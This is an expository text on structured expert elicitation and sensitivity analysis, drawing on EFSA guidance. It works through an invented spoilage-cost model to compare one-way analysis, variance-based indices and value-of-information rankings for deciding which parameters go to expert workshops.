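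A more ambitious approach is to calculate how much the judgements leave undecided. Oakley and O'Hagan (2007) object that fitting a standard family forces the expert's beliefs into its shape and ignores the many other distributions that would match the same answers. Their nonparametric method assumes no particular family and models the facilitator's uncertainty about the expert's whole density curve. The facilitator starts with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves, centred on a plausible shape. Each judgement fixes an area under the curve, such as 0.25 to the left of the lower quartile, and the facilitator uses it to update the probabilities of the possible curves. The result is a range of curves whose width shows how much uncertainty remains after a few judgements.

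The tail still depends partly on the starting shape. Gosling, O'Hagan and Oakley, in *Nonparametric elicitation for heavy-tailed prior distributions* (2007), start from a Student-t distribution to allow for heavy tails. An analyst still has to make an assumption about the tail, but this method makes that assumption easier to examine. The method also accepts other kinds of judgement, such as the most probable value.

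For everyday use, EFSA recommends the simpler method of rerunning the model with slightly different distributions, for example with a mean of 0.53 instead of the experts' 0.50, to see whether the result changes materially. EFSA says that in practice risk assessments are rarely critically sensitive to this imprecision, though it gives no figures.

In the worked example, how the model uses the parameter determines whether the choice between the lognormal and the log-Student-t matters. If the result depends on whether the value exceeds 50, the choice hardly matters, because both distributions give a probability of about 30%. If it depends on whether the value exceeds 100, the lognormal gives 1.6% and the log-Student-t 4.6%. Further questions about the tail would be worth the experts' time only in the second case, and asking what could cause such a high value would help more than asking for another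 percentile.

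## The rough first estimate for every parameter

Only the few parameters that reach a workshop get detailed judgements of quartiles and tails. Choosing those parameters first requires a rough idea of how uncertain every parameter is. In its 2014 guidance, EFSA assigns this task to the working group, the scientists who build the model and write the assessment.

### Parameters that need no elicitation

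After the literature search, a parameter can skip elicitation in three cases:

- **Value known.** The search finds a precise value, or one with negligible measurement error. The analysts put it into the model and stop treating the parameter as uncertain.
- **Uncertainty well quantified.** The search finds an estimate with a known error, such as a statistical analysis that reports a standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the truth that chance in the data would produce). The analysts use the estimate as the mean of the distribution and the standard error as its standard deviation. A normal distribution will often do unless the error is large.
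- **Uncertainty requires small inflation.** The search finds a good figure, but for a slightly different quantity. The analysts borrow it and widen the uncertainty to cover the difference.

EFSA's example of a borrowed figure is the incubation period of an animal infection that nobody has studied, when the period for a similar infection is known. Let X be the quantity the model needs and Y the similar one. The analysts judge how large the difference X − Y might be and give it a standard deviation s. If they know Y exactly, X gets a normal distribution with mean Y and standard deviation s. If Y has its own standard deviation t, X gets the same distribution as Y, but with the standard deviation raised to

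√(t² + s²)

Suppose a study puts the mean incubation period of the similar infection at 20 days with a standard error of 3 days, and the analysts set s at 1 day. The new standard deviation is √(9 + 1), or 3.16 days. The formula adds squares because the variances of unrelated errors add, and a variance is the square of a standard deviation. The analysts' guess widens the distribution by only 5% because the study's error is much larger than s. If s were 3 days, the standard deviation would be 4.24 days, and the guess would contribute as much variance as the study.

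EFSA therefore insists that s be small, and much smaller than the uncertainties about the other parameters in the model. These uncertainties are hard to compare directly, because one parameter may be in days and another in tonnes. The relevant comparison is how far each one moves the model's result, which the analysts only learn when they rank the parameters. A cautious team could leave a borrowed parameter in the ranking with its widened standard deviation, which takes two more runs of the model.

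The recipe also centres X on the borrowed figure, even when the difference is more likely to go one way than the other. Hart, O'Hagan and colleagues (2016), in *Training Course on Steering an Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describe a course they ran for EFSA's staff and experts. One exercise estimates how a fungal disease of citrus might enter Spain on imported fruit. The model needs the weight of a whole fruit, but the available figures, such as 160 grams for an orange, cover only the edible portion. A whole orange weighs more than its edible portion, so the analysts would have to raise the mean as well as widen the distribution.

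EFSA considers all these exemptions relatively rare. More often there is relevant evidence but it is inconclusive: several estimates that can't be properly combined statistically, data on something not quite similar enough, or data of doubtful quality. One example from the citrus exercise is the proportion of imported fruit that is infected. One calculation starts from an infection rate of 2% in orchards sprayed with fungicide and reduces it to account for inspections at both ends of the journey, giving 10 infected fruit per million, with a range of 3 to 35. Another works backwards from 100 discoveries in 36,729 lots inspected in the Netherlands and gives 7.67 per million, with a range of 2.19 to 26.9. The two results are close, but the first calculation depends on infection varying a lot between consignments and the second on its being the same in every lot, so somebody still has to judge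 how much weight to give the agreement.

Real assessments show the same shortage of usable data. For *Avian influenza*, an opinion EFSA published in 2017, the analysts found data for only a few of the model's parameters, which they held constant, and experts judged most of the others. *Report on the methodology applied by EFSA to provide a quantitative assessment* (2019) describes how another EFSA team approached ranking plant pests. The team relied on statistics alone only where it had solid figures, for example from official European surveys. If data for one citrus species were missing or incomplete, the team could estimate all citrus fruits together and allow for the differences between species in the uncertainty. This is similar to EFSA's rule for borrowed figures, and the team acknowledged that it might also need expert judgement.

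### A best estimate and a margin of error

For each remaining parameter, the working group makes a minimal assessment. It reviews the evidence and agrees on a best estimate, m, and then on a margin of error, s, such that the true value probably lies between m − s and m + s. It then picks a family of distributions that suits the parameter, such as the normal or gamma, and uses the one with mean m and standard deviation s.

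In minimal assessment, the group is asked for a mean and standard deviation under more familiar names. EFSA does not ask for these in workshops. It deliberately leaves the phrase "margin of error" loose at first, then defines it more exactly. For the margin of error, s, to be the standard deviation of a normal distribution, the group should think the value roughly twice as likely to be within s of the mean as outside that range.

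EFSA asks the group to be *at least* twice as certain that the value is inside the range as outside it, because overconfident people who aim for exactly twice will tend to choose too small an s. A group that is three times as certain gives the range a 75% probability. In a normal distribution, such a range extends 1.15 standard deviations either side of the mean, but the group records it as one standard deviation. The final distribution is therefore 15% wider than what the members believe, which offsets some of their overconfidence.

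Asking for three-to-one odds instead of two to one may not widen the ranges enough to offset overconfidence. Suppose a group gives two-to-one odds that its ranges contain the truth, but they do so only half the time. Its margins would have to be about 48% wider to serve as standard deviations, and moving to three to one would supply only about a third of that. The rule also relies on people being able to feel the difference between two to one and three to one. They may not be able to, since O'Hagan's class gave about the same limit for the taxi journey whether it was 95% sure or almost sure.

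Hart and O'Hagan's course produced some evidence on how unstable such ranges are. Most participants were EFSA staff or experts, the kind of people who make minimal assessments. The participants judged the average time of a shuttle journey from Parma to Milan's Linate airport. Everyone gave a range they were 90% sure of and a "credible" range they were almost certain of, but some gave the 90% range first and others gave the credible range first.

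| Average width of the range, in minutes | 90% range first | Credible range first |
|---|---|---|
| 90% range | 49.8 | 37.3 |
| Credible range | 107.1 | 71.3 |

People who began with the credible range and then narrowed it gave a 90% range a quarter narrower than people who began with the 90% range. Only about 30 people used each order and the differences were not statistically significant, though they were in the same direction in all three runs of the course. Hart and colleagues also noticed that some participants confused the average journey with a single journey. A working group can make the same mistake by setting s to the spread of individual cases when the parameter is their mean.

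In minimal assessment, the group chooses m before s, whereas experts in a SHELF workshop set their limits first. Choosing m first encourages the anchoring that the workshop is designed to prevent, and EFSA's only safeguard is asking for "at least" two to one. A group could discuss extreme values before it settles on m, which would take a few minutes per parameter.

A single margin also works poorly for a quantity that could be many times larger than the best estimate but cannot fall below zero. Another of the course's exercises concerns meat from wild African animals that travellers bring into Europe illegally. It cites a study that estimated that 8.6 tonnes enter Switzerland each year, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 68.8 tonnes. If a lognormal distribution describes that uncertainty, the equivalent of one standard deviation is roughly 6 tonnes downwards and 18 tonnes upwards. Using 18 tonnes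 in both directions would make the model's lower input negative, which is impossible for an amount of meat.

For such cases, Hart and colleagues let the group choose separate margins above and below m, an option missing from the 2014 guidance. With two margins, no single number can serve as the standard deviation. The analyst can instead fit a skewed distribution to m and the ends of the range, as with workshop judgements.

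### A model of spoiled consignments

A small invented model can show what minimal assessment produces. An importer of perishable goods wants to know what spoilage will cost next year. In thousands of euros,

yearly cost = N × p × c + f

where N is the number of consignments, p the share of them that spoils, c the cost of each spoiled consignment, and f a fixed cost that the importer pays whatever happens. None of the four qualifies for an exemption, so the analysts choose an m and an s for each.

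| Parameter | m | s | Range from m − s to m + s | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, consignments per year | 100 | 10 | 90 to 110 | Normal |
| p, share spoiled | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.08 | Beta |
| c, cost per spoiled consignment (€ thousand) | 2 | 1 | 1 to 3 | Gamma |
| f, fixed cost (€ thousand) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | Normal |

With every parameter at its best estimate, the cost is 100 × 0.05 × 2 + 1 = 11, or €11,000. This is also the mean of the simulated costs if the parameters are independent, because this model, unlike the mosquito model, doesn't multiply an uncertain number by itself.

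The choice of distribution takes a little thought even at this rough stage. A normal distribution works for N and f because zero is ten standard deviations below the best estimate for N and five below it for f. For p, a normal distribution would give a probability of nearly 5% to a negative share of spoiled consignments, and for c it would give about 2% to a negative cost. A beta distribution avoids this for p. Its two constants follow from m and s:

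- a = m × [m(1 − m)/s² − 1], which is about 2.59
- b = (1 − m) × [m(1 − m)/s² − 1], which is about 49.2

For c, the gamma distribution needs a shape of m²/s² = 4 and a rate of m/s² = 2. It gives a probability of about 71% to values between 1 and 3, so it is still consistent, after the change of distribution family, with the analysts' belief that the value is at least twice as likely to be inside that range as outside it.

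### Judging without outside experts

EFSA admits that minimal assessment is crude. The working group makes the judgements without outside experts and ignores the principles of good elicitation that EFSA recommends everywhere else. Members don't have to write down their private judgements first, and they discuss each best estimate until they reach a consensus. Yet these rough figures determine which parameters the outside experts will judge.

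EFSA argues that the parameters left with rough distributions account for only a small part of the uncertainty in the result, so it is enough to get the main features of their uncertainty "more or less right". This is a good argument if the right parameters went to the workshops. But the ranking used to choose those parameters depends on the rough distributions, so EFSA is partly assuming what it needs to show.

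The danger comes mainly from margins that are too narrow. Suppose the importer's analysts had looked at last year's spoilage figure and set the margin for p at 0.005 instead of 0.03. The parameter would have looked much less important than it is and might have missed its workshop. The narrow distribution would then have gone into the final simulation without any expert having a chance to object. A margin that is too wide is more likely to send the parameter to a workshop, where the experts can correct it. That wastes expert time, which may be expensive, but it doesn't understate uncertainty. This seems to be a better reason for EFSA's "at least" than the one EFSA gives.

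The first estimates have to rely partly on the analysts. In its advice on prioritising uncertainties, EFSA points out that early choices must rest on expert judgement or a preliminary model, because the real model is still being developed. Asking outside experts about every parameter to decide which ones to ask them about would defeat the purpose of prioritising. EFSA's analysts are also scientists who know the field, and they can add members to their team or question outside specialists while specifying the model. Relying on analysts is harder to justify at a company or agency whose modellers are statisticians who know little about the subject.

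The method also works better when the group takes it seriously. EFSA wants carefully considered values, with the judgements and the sensitivity analysis documented in full, so that a reader who knows the subject can challenge a margin that looks too narrow. On Hart and O'Hagan's course, by contrast, groups were told not to take too long, and had 40 minutes to discuss the evidence, assess every parameter in their example and run the sensitivity analysis. That may be fine for an exercise, but in a real assessment, a few more minutes on each margin would take much less time than a workshop on the wrong parameter.

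If the experts' distribution from the first workshop is much wider than the group's minimal assessment of the same parameter, the group has probably been overconfident about other parameters too. It should then widen the margins for those parameters and rank them again before choosing the remaining workshops.

Few other organisations seem to have adopted the procedure. *Review of SEE guidelines*, a comparison of published advice on structured expert elicitation, lists only one guideline that combines minimal assessments with a sensitivity analysis, although it lists five that say uncertainty in an elicited quantity should affect the model or the decision. EFSA has kept minimal assessment. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (2018) still includes it among the ways to make probability judgements. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*,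 published the same year, reserves it for the least important parameters and suggests semi-formal elicitation for those of intermediate importance. EFSA working groups now use semi-formal elicitation frequently, according to *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin et al., 2024).

Minimal assessments, even careful ones, are not enough for the final analysis, because EFSA considers that the result "would not constitute any meaningful characterisation of uncertainty". The importer's analysts could already run 10,000 simulations from the four distributions in the table and report a range around €11,000, but under EFSA's rule they would have to warn that their conclusions may not be robust.

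## Ranking parameters by their effect on the result

Once every parameter has a best estimate m and a margin of error s, the analysts can calculate a ranking. EFSA warns that choosing parameters by intuition instead generally leads to poor choices. A parameter's importance depends on how steeply the model's result responds to it and how uncertain it is, and people find it hard to combine the two in their heads.

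The steepness is the derivative, the change in the result per unit change in the parameter when the others stay at their best estimates. EFSA calls it the local sensitivity index. In the importer's model, where yearly cost = N × p × c + f in thousands of euros, the derivative is p × c, or 0.1, for the number of consignments N, and 1 for the fixed cost f. N has the larger expected effect on the cost, even though the derivative for f is ten times as large, because N has a margin of 10 and f a margin of only 0.2. N can be expected to move the cost by about 1 in either direction, and f by about 0.2.

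Derivatives also depend on the choice of units. The derivative is 200 for the share spoiled, p, and 5 for the cost per spoiled consignment, c. If the analysts wrote p as a percentage, its derivative would drop to 2 and p would rank below c. Multiplying each derivative by the parameter's margin removes the dependence on units.

*Uncertainty representation for early phase clinical test evaluations* (Graziadio and Wilson, 2020) describes a SHELF exercise in Newcastle and a model of a home urine test that warns patients with chronic lung disease of a flare-up. Among other results, the model estimated the probability that a patient who suspects a flare-up really has one and is admitted to hospital. The parameter with the most influence on this result was the probability that a family doctor or nurse who suspects a flare-up sends the patient to hospital. The test's sensitivity, its probability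 of detecting a real flare-up, had little influence.

The experts put the sensitivity at 0.9 (range 0.8 to 0.97) and the referral probability at 0.2 (range 0.05 to 0.4). In the published formula, moving the sensitivity across its range changes the probability of admission from 3.8% to 4.7%, while doing the same with the referral probability changes it from about 2% to about 7%. A 1% change in the sensitivity has a larger effect than a 1% change in the referral probability, but the referral probability matters more to the result because the experts were much less sure about it.

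This is one example, and EFSA cites no experiments on how badly scientists rank parameters by intuition. For prioritising uncertainties, EFSA still accepts a simple approximate method in which experts rate the size of each uncertainty and its influence on separate scales, which at least makes them consider both. When there is a model to run, however, a calculation takes little extra work.

### One-way analysis

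The simplest calculation that EFSA accepts is one-way sensitivity analysis. The analysts run the model with one parameter at m − s and all the others at their best estimates, then run it again with that parameter at m + s. The absolute difference between the two results measures the parameter's importance. A model with 40 parameters needs 80 runs.

| Parameter | Cost at m − s (€ thousand) | Cost at m + s (€ thousand) | Difference |
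|---|---|---|---|
| p, share spoiled | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| c, cost per spoiled consignment | 6 | 16 | 10 |
| N, consignments per year | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| f, fixed cost | 10.8 | 11.2 | 0.4 |

The importer's analysts would therefore rank p first and c a close second. If they had set the margin for p too narrowly, at 0.005, the difference for p would have been only 2, the same as for N.

One-way analysis can also go wrong when the margins are right. Suppose a model's result is Y = (X − m)², where m is the best estimate of X. This could describe the growth lost when a bacterium is kept above or below its ideal temperature. X is the model's only parameter, so it causes all the uncertainty in the result. But the result is s² at both m − s and m + s, so the difference is zero and X appears not to matter. Analysts can catch this case by also checking whether the result at m, which is zero in this example,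 lies between the other two.

A third run does not help with parameters that act jointly. If Y = (X₁ − m₁) × (X₂ − m₂), where m₁ and m₂ are the best estimates, Y is zero whenever either parameter is at its best estimate. One-way analysis always holds at least one of them there, so it gives both an importance of zero. The importer's model has a milder form of this problem. Raising p to 0.08 adds 6 to the cost, and raising c to 3 adds 5. Adding these increases to the original cost gives 22, but the model gives 25 when both parameters are high, because each of the additional spoiled consignments also costs more.

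In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) object that one-way analysis explores little of the space of possible parameter values when there are many parameters. If the possible combinations form a box, moving one parameter at a time from the centre tests only points inside a ball that just touches the sides, and never reaches the corners. The ball fills about half the box with three parameters, but only 0.25% with ten.

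They also reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields. In 34% of them, the sensitivity analysis varied one parameter at a time, although fewer than one in ten of the models were clearly linear. Medical papers often combined a full simulation of the uncertainty with a one-way ranking. Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why modellers keep varying one parameter at a time. For example, the model is less likely to crash, and any change in the result must come from that parameter.

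The geometrical argument measures how much of the box analysts leave unexplored, not how often they rank the parameters wrongly, so it proves less than the paper's title suggests. The review doesn't show how often the rankings were wrong either, because it classified methods without recalculating the rankings. The importer's model is not linear, because it multiplies three parameters together, but a fuller analysis ranks its parameters in the same order as one-way analysis. EFSA expects one-way analysis to give a good selection in fairly simple models with few parameters and prefers a variance-based method for complex ones, which seems reasonable.

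### Dividing up the variance

In a variance-based analysis, all the parameters vary at once according to their distributions, and the analysts work out how much of the variance of the result comes from each. The calculation below assumes that the parameters are independent, meaning that learning one would tell the analysts nothing about the others. (Parameters that depend on one another need separate treatment.)

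The total variance of the importer's cost can be worked out by hand. The average of N² is the square of its mean plus its variance, or 100² + 10², and the same rule applies to p and c. The variance of N × p × c is the product of these three averages minus the square of the mean loss:

(100² + 10²) × (0.05² + 0.03²) × (2² + 1²) − 10² = 71.7

Adding 0.04 for the fixed cost gives 71.74, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about €8,500.

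The first-order index of a parameter Xᵢ is

Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Here E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average result when Xᵢ is fixed at a particular value and the other parameters vary. If p is the parameter, the average cost is 100 × p × 2 + 1, or 200p + 1. Its variance is 200² × 0.03², or 36, so the first-order index of p is 36 / 71.74, about 50%.

This share is the proportion of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the parameter's exact value were known. Oakley and O'Hagan (2004), in *Probabilistic sensitivity analysis of complex models*, point out that learning a particular value can increase the variance. If the importer learned that p was 0.10, twice the best estimate, the remaining variance would be about 105, because uncertainty about c matters more when more consignments spoil. Averaged over the possible values of p, the remaining variance is 35.74.

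The total index is

E[Var(Y | all parameters except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

This is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if somebody learned every parameter except Xᵢ. For p, with N and c known, the remaining variance is N² × c² × 0.03². Its average is 10,100 × 5 × 0.0009, or 45.45, which is 63% of the total.

| Parameter | One-way difference | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
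| p | 12 | 50% | 63% |
| c | 10 | 35% | 48% |
| N | 2 | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| f | 0.4 | 0.06% | 0.06% |

The gap between a parameter's total and first-order indices measures interaction, the part of its effect that depends on the values of other parameters. For p and c the gap is about 13 percentage points, almost entirely because they are multiplied together. The fixed cost is added on, so it has no gap. The first-order indices sum to about 86% because they leave interactions out. The total indices sum to about 114% because they count each interaction once for every parameter involved.

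The one-way and first-order results agree here because the cost is a straight-line function of each parameter when the others stay fixed. In such a model, the square of half the one-way difference equals the variance in the numerator of the first-order index. For example, a difference of 12 gives a variance of 6² = 36. The two rankings can differ when the relationship is curved. For Y = (X − m)², the one-way difference is zero but the first-order index is 100%.

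The first-order index can also miss parameters that affect the result only through interactions. For example, suppose Y = (X₁ − m₁) × (X₂ − m₂), where X₁ and X₂ are independent and have means m₁ and m₂. The average of Y is zero whatever the value of X₁, and the same holds for X₂, so both first-order indices are zero even though both total indices are 100%.

Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020) write in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* that analysts typically use first-order indices to decide which parameters to study further and total indices to find those they can safely ignore. Oakley and O'Hagan similarly argue that the first-order index indicates where research has the greatest potential to reduce uncertainty, and that the total index has no comparable meaning.

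The total index deserves more weight in expert elicitation than this suggests. Experts in a workshop replace a rough distribution with a more careful one, which may well be wider, rather than discovering the parameter's true value. The analysts therefore also need to know how much the result's variance would change if a margin were wrong, and in the importer's model they can work this out from the total index. Doubling the margin for p would add three times 45.45 to the variance, raising it from 72 to 208, while doubling the margin for N would raise it only to 77.

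Some analysts use a simpler measure, the squared correlation between a parameter and the result across the simulated values. Graziadio and Wilson ranked their parameters this way after drawing 200,000 samples. With the urine test in use, the referral probability had a squared correlation of 0.70 with hospital admissions, and the next highest parameter had 0.12. Analysts can calculate this measure without running the model again, but it captures only the linear part of a relationship. If Y = (X − m)² and X is distributed symmetrically about m, the squared correlation is zero even though X completely determines Y. Graziadio and Wilson call their use of correlations relatively simplistic.

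### Simulation and emulators

Most models are too complex to solve by hand, so analysts estimate the total index by simulation. For p, they draw a random value for every parameter and run the model, then draw a new value for p alone and run it again. Suppose the first set is N = 95, p = 0.04, c = 2.5 and f = 1.1, which gives a cost of 10.6. If the new value of p is 0.07, the cost becomes 17.7. Half the squared difference between the two results is about 25. Averaged over thousands of such pairs, this figure approaches 45.45, the variance in the numerator of the total index.

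To estimate the first-order index of p, the analysts compare pairs of runs that have the same value of p but different values of every other parameter. If p has a large effect, the two results in a pair tend to be both high or both low. The covariance between the paired results estimates the variance due to p alone.

Analysts can get both indices from the same runs. They draw two tables of random values, A and B, with a row for each run and a column for each parameter. Then, for each parameter, they make a copy of A with that parameter's column taken from B. According to *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020), the standard approach takes n × (d + 2) runs, where n is the number of rows and d the number of parameters. With 10,000 rows, the importer's model needs 60,000 runs, which a computer finishes almost at once. A model with 40 parameters would need 42,000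 runs even with 1,000 rows.

Several formulas can turn the runs into total indices. Puy and colleagues compared eight of them on thousands of randomly constructed models and found that the half-squared-difference formula was among the most accurate, both for ranking parameters and for estimating the indices. They also cite evidence that the shape of the input distributions can affect the estimates enough to reverse the order of parameters. An analyst who chose the distribution families quickly could therefore repeat the ranking with different ones.

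If a single run of the model takes minutes or hours, running it thousands of times is impractical. Analysts can instead build an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the model. They run the real model at a limited number of well-spread combinations of parameter values and fit a Gaussian process to the results. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves, which Oakley and O'Hagan have also applied to experts' beliefs. Here it describes what the model would probably produce at untried combinations. The method assumes the model is smooth, so that a result at one point is informative about results nearby.

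Oakley and O'Hagan tested this on an artificial model with 15 parameters whose true indices they could calculate. Using 250 runs, they correctly separated the five important parameters from the five minor ones and the five that hardly mattered. They estimated that interactions caused 29% of the variance, when the true figure was 28%. A conventional simulation would have needed 15,360 runs for similar accuracy.

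They then applied the method to a simulator of an oil reservoir with 40 uncertain parameters, using 101 runs. Three parameters accounted for about 94% of the variance in the pressure at one well, and the other 37 together for about 4%. At other wells and times, the same two parameters always ranked highest, though sometimes in reverse order. This pattern makes it worthwhile to concentrate expert time on a few parameters, but it comes from one model, and the parameters had notional distributions chosen for the demonstration.

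An emulator adds its own error. *Metamodel-based sensitivity analysis* (2016) recommends using the emulator's full distribution, because treating its average prediction as the real model can bias the indices and hides the uncertainty that the emulator introduces. If the indices of two parameters differ by less than that uncertainty, more runs of the real model are needed to rank them.

### The value of learning a parameter

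A parameter can cause most of the variance in a result without affecting which decision is best. Oakley (2009), in *Decision-theoretic sensitivity analysis for complex computer models*, argues that variance-based measures may therefore misstate a parameter's importance when the model is meant to inform a decision. The alternative is to rank parameters by their value of partial perfect information, the amount a decision-maker would expect to gain from learning one parameter exactly before choosing.

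Suppose the importer can pay €12,000 a year for refrigeration that prevents all spoilage. It would remove the variable loss N × p × c, whose mean is €10,000. The importer pays the fixed cost f either way, so f cannot affect the choice. On current knowledge, refrigeration costs €2,000 more than it is expected to save, so the importer should decline it.

The value of learning a parameter is

(lowest expected cost now) − (average of the lowest expected costs after learning the parameter)

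To keep the arithmetic simple, let each parameter be either m − s or m + s, with equal probability. If the importer learns that p is 0.08, the expected loss is €16,000, and buying refrigeration saves €4,000. If p is 0.02, the expected loss is €4,000 and the importer declines refrigeration as before. Learning p therefore saves €4,000 half the time and is worth €2,000. By the same reasoning, learning c is worth €1,500, since the expected loss is €15,000 if c is high. Learning N is worth nothing, because even with 110 consignments the expected loss is only €11,000, less than the price of refrigeration.

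The values change with the price, although the variance shares stay the same:

| Price of refrigeration (€) | Best choice now | Value of learning p (€) | Value of learning c (€) | Value of learning N (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Buy | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | Either | 3,000 | 2,500 | 500 |
| 12,000 | Decline | 2,000 | 1,500 | 0 |
| 20,000 | Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Information is most valuable when the two options are equally attractive, because even a small finding can then change the choice. At €20,000, no single parameter can change which option is chosen.

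The exact zeros come partly from allowing each parameter only two values. With the analysts' beta and gamma distributions, p has a small chance of being much higher than 0.08, so learning it would be worth about €300 even at a price of €20,000. At €12,000, learning p is worth about €1,600, learning c about €1,200 and learning N less than €10. The order is the same, but analysts who want to rule a parameter out should use its full distribution.

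These figures are also in euros, unlike a share of variance. *Value of Information* (2017) explains that further information is always expected to improve the best decision or leave it unchanged, so the value of knowing something perfectly is an upper limit on the value of any study of it. A workshop leaves some uncertainty, so for this decision it would be worth less than the limit, provided that the rough distributions are sound.

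### When to rank by decisions instead of variance

Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, describe two real cases in which the choice of measure mattered. The first is a proposed basin to hold floodwater from the Danube in Bavaria. In an intermediate version of their model, with a discount rate of 2% a year, the estimated cost was €41.8 million and the estimated benefit was €48.5 million, so building the basin was the better choice.

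The most important of the three reported parameters was the indirect damage from floods as a proportion of the direct damage. It had a first-order index of 0.34, and learning it was worth €215,000. The height of the dikes had an index of 0.05, but learning it was worth only €200. With a discount rate of 1%, the expected net benefit rose to €27.7 million and the value of learning any parameter fell practically to zero, but the first-order indices did not change.

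In the second case, Swiss engineers compared three possible sites for storing nuclear waste underground, partly by the probability that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. Experts had supplied the model's parameters through a systematic elicitation. The rate at which the rock is rising had a large first-order index at every site. But faster uplift raised the probability of exposure at all three, and the same site remained the safest whatever the rate. Learning the rate would therefore not have changed the choice of site, and the same was true of every other parameter in the model. The elicitation was not necessarily wasted, because this was a simplified analysis of one of 13 selection criteria, and the probability of exposure still had to be estimated.

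The two rankings coincide when the decision is to state a single number and the penalty is the square of the error. The value of learning a parameter, divided by the value of learning all of them, then equals its first-order index. Ranking parameters by variance therefore amounts to assuming that a model's users want only an accurate estimate. This is a sensible default for an agency such as EFSA, which supplies risk assessments for others to act on and may not know what options they will consider. It also suits early studies such as Graziadio and Wilson's, who wanted to calculate the value of information for the urine test but did not yet have the costs and health effects they needed.

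Analysts should switch to the decision-based ranking when they can list the options and put a value on the outcomes. If they are unsure of the price or the discount rate, they can repeat the calculation for several plausible values, as in the table for the importer. A parameter that ranks high near the point where the best choice changes deserves attention, even if learning more about it would be worth nothing at the central estimate.

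If a parameter's margin is too narrow, the value of learning that parameter can wrongly come out as zero. With a margin of 0.005 for p, the expected loss would have been €9,000 or €11,000. Neither is enough to justify refrigeration, which costs €12,000, so learning p would have seemed worthless. In a variance-based ranking, the same mistake would have lowered p's position but kept it on the list. It is safer to calculate both rankings and to widen the margin of any parameter that has a large variance share but no apparent value, to check whether the value is still zero.

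Straub and colleagues also consider how often learning a parameter would change the decision. In an invented example with three flood defences, learning a parameter that governs the size of floods had a 0.37 probability of changing the choice, and learning the strength of the cheapest defence had a 0.36 probability. But learning the first was worth €336,000 and learning the second €459,000, because the changes that followed from the second saved more money. The probability of a change is easier to explain, but it doesn't account for how much the change would save.

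The same example shows why analysts should leave pure chance out of the ranking. Knowing the largest future flood in advance would have been worth €1.88 million, twice as much as knowing all the other parameters together, but no expert can know it. Experts can help only with the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge.

Until recently, the main obstacle to using this measure was computing time. The obvious method needs two nested loops. Analysts draw a value for the parameter of interest, simulate the other parameters many times to find the best option for that value, and repeat with the next value. Strong, Oakley and Brennan (2013), in *Estimating Multiparameter Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information*, give the example of a medical model that simulates 10,000 patients in each run. With 1,000 draws in each loop, it would have to simulate ten billion patients.

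Their own method reuses a single ordinary simulation. For each option, the analysts plot the simulated benefit against the parameter and fit a smooth curve to the points. The curve estimates the option's average benefit at each value of the parameter. The analysts then pick the best option at each simulated value, average the resulting benefits and subtract the average benefit of the option that is best on current knowledge. For reliability problems in engineering, *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (2021) likewise describes a calculation that needs no extra runs of the model.

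### Parameters that matter together

If refrigeration costs €20,000, learning both p and c is worth €1,000 in the two-value version of the model, although learning either one alone is worth nothing. When both are high, which happens a quarter of the time, the expected loss is 100 × 0.08 × 3, or €24,000, so refrigeration saves €4,000. Ranking the importer's parameters one at a time would miss this value and suggest that none of them needs a workshop.

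At a price of €12,000, by contrast, learning both parameters is worth €3,000, less than the €3,500 sum of their separate values. Learning either one is often enough to show that refrigeration is worth buying, so some of the information is redundant. Analysts therefore cannot find the value of a group by adding up the values of its individual parameters.

Oakley and O'Hagan warn that the two parameters with the largest first-order indices are not necessarily the best pair to learn. Learning a pair removes variance equal to the sum of their separate contributions plus their interaction. For p and c this is 36 + 25 + 9 = 70, almost 98% of the total. The top two are therefore the best pair in the importer's model, but in another model, two parameters with modest indices and a strong interaction could remove more variance than the top two.

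Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since 40 parameters form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. The analysts can start by calculating the value of learning all the parameters at once. If that is close to zero, as it was for the Swiss sites, no group can matter to the decision and they can stop there. Otherwise, they can calculate values for groups that make practical sense, such as parameters that the same experts could judge in one workshop. Strong and colleagues designed their method partly for this purpose, because a new study often provides information about several related parameters, such as a set of costs. If one panel of shippers and insurers could judge both p and c, the importer's analysts should rank the two as a single item.

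## Deciding how many parameters get a workshop

After ranking the parameters, analysts still have to decide how many get a workshop. EFSA bases that decision on the budget. O'Hagan's account of the same procedure in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* implies a different test, because he accepts rough distributions for parameters that do not materially change the model's result. If the two tests conflict, for example because five parameters matter but the budget covers workshops for only two, the team should report how much of the uncertainty still depends on rough distributions.

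People who build diagnostic software face the same problem. *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (Ng and Abramson, 2013) discusses a program that diagnoses diseases of the lymph system using a network of probabilities that an expert supplied. Refining such probabilities generally takes more time than any other part of the elicitation. Ng and Abramson used sensitivity analysis to look for the point beyond which further refinement would hardly improve the program.

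### How much one panel can do

By EFSA's figures, the first parameter takes a day and four to six take two days in total, so each one after the first takes only a fifth to a third of a day. Most of the effort goes into recruiting and training a panel, and adding a parameter that the same panel can judge takes fairly little extra work.

Before they invite anyone, the organisers have to decide how many workshops to hold, how long each will last and which parameters each will cover. EFSA warns that busy experts can rarely stay longer than planned or come back for a second meeting. In its invented example about bacteria, it proposes a day and a half for a single parameter because the experts have a lot of varied evidence to absorb.

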